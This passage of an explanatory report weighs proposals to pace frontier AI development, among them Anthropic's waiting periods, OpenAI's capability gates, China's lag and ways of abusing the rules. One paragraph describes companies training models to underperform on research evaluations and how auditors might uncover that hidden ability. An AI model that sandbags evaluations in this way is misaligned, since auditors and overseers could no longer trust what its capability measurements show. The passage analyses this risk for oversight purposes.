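| 12 months | 12.3 | 13.3 | 13.9 | 17.2 |
| 4 months | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| 1 month | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 4.3 |

Anthropic's 14-day rule would have little effect at present. METR learned of three unreleased models that finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. At the end of October, a nine-month rule would have barred all three from capability research. A 90-day rule would have allowed the July model, and a 14-day rule would have held back only a model less than two weeks old. The 14-day rule would not delay a company that spends two weeks testing each new model before its researchers may use it.

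Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer of a 14-day wait so inadequate that it leaves him nearly speechless. He imagines that six more generations of Claude might follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. These are upper limits on the delay, because researchers would keep working with the previous model during each wait. Häggström thinks developers should stop altogether. Amodei presents the 14-day wait as an experiment and a small first step, and he may lengthen it. The experiment could at least show whether a company can tell capability research from safety research in practice, which a longer wait would also require.

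Anthropic's other measure has a more obvious downside. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The delay is at least six weeks, and Anthropic will extend it if its security and safety work isn't satisfactory by then. Amodei says no incident prompted it. Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though that number doesn't show how many were serious or how many remain.

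Anthropic has also held back full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. These steps restrict what the company does with models it already has, while the delay in pretraining restricts what it can build next. No outside rule required the delay, but Anthropic decides when its work is good enough to resume.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that a federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further, and that complying with it shouldn't protect companies from being sued. He objects to the strategy behind Amodei's essay. Amodei believes Anthropic creates a "race to the top", in which other companies copy its good practices to compete for staff and customers. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's progress also pushes those companies to race towards superintelligence, and that even the best current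 practices are far from adequate. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, and that good practices can spread from a company in second place, though less powerfully.

Mowshowitz adds that Amodei gives little argument for his claim that careful operation can make the risks very small. The proposals depend heavily on that claim. A 90-day wait may be a sensible precaution if care and a modest delay are enough. But if nobody yet knows how to control a system far more able than people, the wait only postpones the problem unless researchers solve it in time.

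### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Amodei's second essay came out. They argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In their view, people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system, one that reliably does what they intend, if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people's abilities grow.

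Amodei's waiting period is a rate limit, so a company would have to wait even if its new model were safe, and could proceed when the time was up even if nobody had learned anything. OpenAI instead proposes a series of gates, and a developer would have to show at each one that its safeguards are sufficient. Developers could pass several gates in a year if safety research went quickly, or be stuck at one indefinitely if it stalled. Anews traces the idea to a November 22 essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wanted developers to agree in advance on how much better monitoring must become before they cross each threshold.

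A rule could require both a minimum wait and proof of adequate safeguards for a model. OpenAI's statement sets no dates or numbers for its limits. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot. He expects that monitoring and alignment will limit progress first, and that the question of how much smarter than people AI should become will arise soon afterwards.

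Altman and Brockman say that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but they don't say who would decide on its behalf. Such a limit would also be hard to turn into a measurable threshold. OpenAI calls perplexity, the main measure it proposes, its closest approximation to a model's IQ, but no particular perplexity score marks the point at which a system becomes twice as clever as a person, or too clever for people to supervise.

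They also write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, and that every leading developer should make the same commitment. The commitment would be easier to test if OpenAI named a result that would make it stop.

### Whether China would take the lead

Anything that slows only American companies gives Chinese ones a chance to catch up. How much of a chance depends on how far behind they are and how much they rely on American work.

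ChinaTalk, a publication that covers technology in China, estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind without American work to follow. The second figure draws on research by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which by itself should give them a lead of around 13 months. The think tank estimates that Chinese companies recover about 6.5 months of that lead through distillation, in which they train their own models on the outputs of stronger American ones.

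Chinese companies also benefit less directly. They can buy training data and practice tasks for a fraction of the price a few months after American companies do, read about techniques that have already worked, or steal secrets. ChinaTalk therefore suspects that following American companies is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months. It also adds about two months to the current gap because American companies often wait longer to release their best models.

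If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have fewer new models to learn from and would slow too. ChinaTalk concludes that with limits on compute or on the use of AI for research, the United States would lose part of its lead but probably not all of it. Holding finished models back from the public for longer would probably preserve the lead and might extend it, but it wouldn't slow companies' internal development.

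The AI Futures Project puts the raw American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped completely. ChinaTalk's figure of 13 to 14 months is instead how far behind China would be if it had no American work to follow. Both estimates suggest there is time for a slowdown of months but not of several years. Amodei puts the American lead at 6 to 12 months at most, so Anthropic's six weeks would use up 12% to 23% of it if every American company did the same.

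A weakness in this argument is that American companies are already trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new protections have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If that lasts, China will fall further behind at first, but an American slowdown will no longer have much effect on China's progress. ChinaTalk doubts that the protections will work that well. Companies can hide a model's reasoning but not the code it writes or the tools it calls, and Chinese companies can test that code and train on whatever works.

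Theft also complicates the comparison, because if Chinese spies can copy a finished model, a faster American company may only give them a better one to steal. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing down while quickly improving security could eventually leave the United States with a larger lead. Companies would have to use the time for security, as Anthropic says it is doing. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, along with measures against distillation.

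An international agreement could gain years instead of months, but the two governments would have to agree on auditors and give them more access. The agreement would also let a larger compute overhang build up. The AI Futures Project hopes that rules tried at home would make such an agreement easier to design, and that China might adopt similar rules for its own safety.

### How companies and governments could abuse the rules

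Companies would have strong reasons to technically comply with a speed limit while continuing to accelerate. Under the 70% rule, a company could sell computing time to a friendly customer, have the customer generate training data, and then buy that data. It could also train on records of what its ordinary customers did. The AI Futures Project would ban both practices and rely on auditors, whistleblowers and harsh penalties to enforce the ban.

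If a rule depends on measured capability, a company could train its models to do badly in tests of AI research. Auditors could try to recover the hidden ability by training a copy of the model on research tasks, and could use AI systems to search the company's work for signs that it trained the model to do badly. These methods could work if auditors see every internal model. METR's experience suggests that they need that access anyway, since the acceleration at Anthropic showed up clearly only in unreleased models.

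A company could get around a waiting period by giving a nine-month-old model a large amount of new training and calling it the same model. To prevent this, the wait would have to restart after any training that made the model substantially better at research, and someone would have to decide what counts as substantial. The 14-day rule involves a similar judgment, because it covers only models that advance the frontier and Anthropic decides which ones do.

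Governments could abuse the rules too, especially a risk ceiling, because it depends on judgement. Minimum shares of compute apply equally to every company, so they give an official little room to punish one of them. But if three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.4%, 0.6% and 2.5%, the average is about 1.2% and the company has to slow down, although two of the three think its risk is well below the ceiling. An official who chose or pressured one assessor could stop a company that had done nothing wrong, or let a favoured one continue.

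The AI Futures Project would keep each assessor's weight the same for every company. It notes that someone who takes a bribe to overlook misused compute is easier to catch than someone who shades a risk estimate. Using the median instead of the average would reduce the effect of a single extreme estimate, but it would do so even when that assessor had found a real danger. These problems are a good reason to begin with cruder rules, even though they block some safe progress, and to move to a risk ceiling only when several independent assessors have a record that people trust.

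### The case against slowing down at all

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and President Trump disagreed with Amodei's call in September, The Indian Express reports. Brivael Le Pogam, who helped found the AI video company Argil, criticized the second essay in more detail. According to Freedom Bunker, he objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to switch it off. Le Pogam also expects incumbents to write any rules for the largest developers, and those rules to keep newcomers out, because only large companies can afford the lawyers.

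The second objection is weaker against a rule that covers only frontier models, since a start-up whose models are a year behind wouldn't have to wait. But the objection would still apply to a newcomer about to catch up. Under a nine-month rule, that newcomer would have to do its research with its own older and much weaker models, while an established rival used better ones. Letting companies use any model that is old enough, including a competitor's, would reduce this disadvantage.

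Others doubt the motives. Anthropic first raised the idea of a coordinated slowdown in June, and the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the proposal was genuine and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. METR's finding that Anthropic has nearly doubled its pace is consistent with that suspicion, but also with a company being afraid to slow down alone, which is how the signatories of the July letter describe their employers. The six-week delay is some evidence of sincerity, though it is short compared with a year in which Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress.

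Competitors may not follow Anthropic in waiting voluntarily. Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and November 18, Freedom Bunker reports, and a Google employee said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. A voluntary wait puts the company that adopts it at a disadvantage and does little to slow the field if others don't wait too. This is an argument for a law that binds everyone, but opponents of any slowdown can fairly reply that no such law exists and that Anthropic may be falling behind its competitors without any benefit.

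Delay would also lead to more deaths if it postponed cures, the harm that Carlsmith weighed against the risk from AI. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The 75% and 40% in the AI Futures Project's example are guesses that the project itself calls highly uncertain, so they can't show that a slowdown would reduce the danger enough to justify those deaths.

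The amount of progress lost to a mistaken slowdown depends on the rule. If the sceptics are right that AI contributes little to AI research, say a tenth of current progress, a nine-month lag would lengthen a four-month doubling time to only about 4.3 months. A complete pause would also stop the other nine-tenths of progress.
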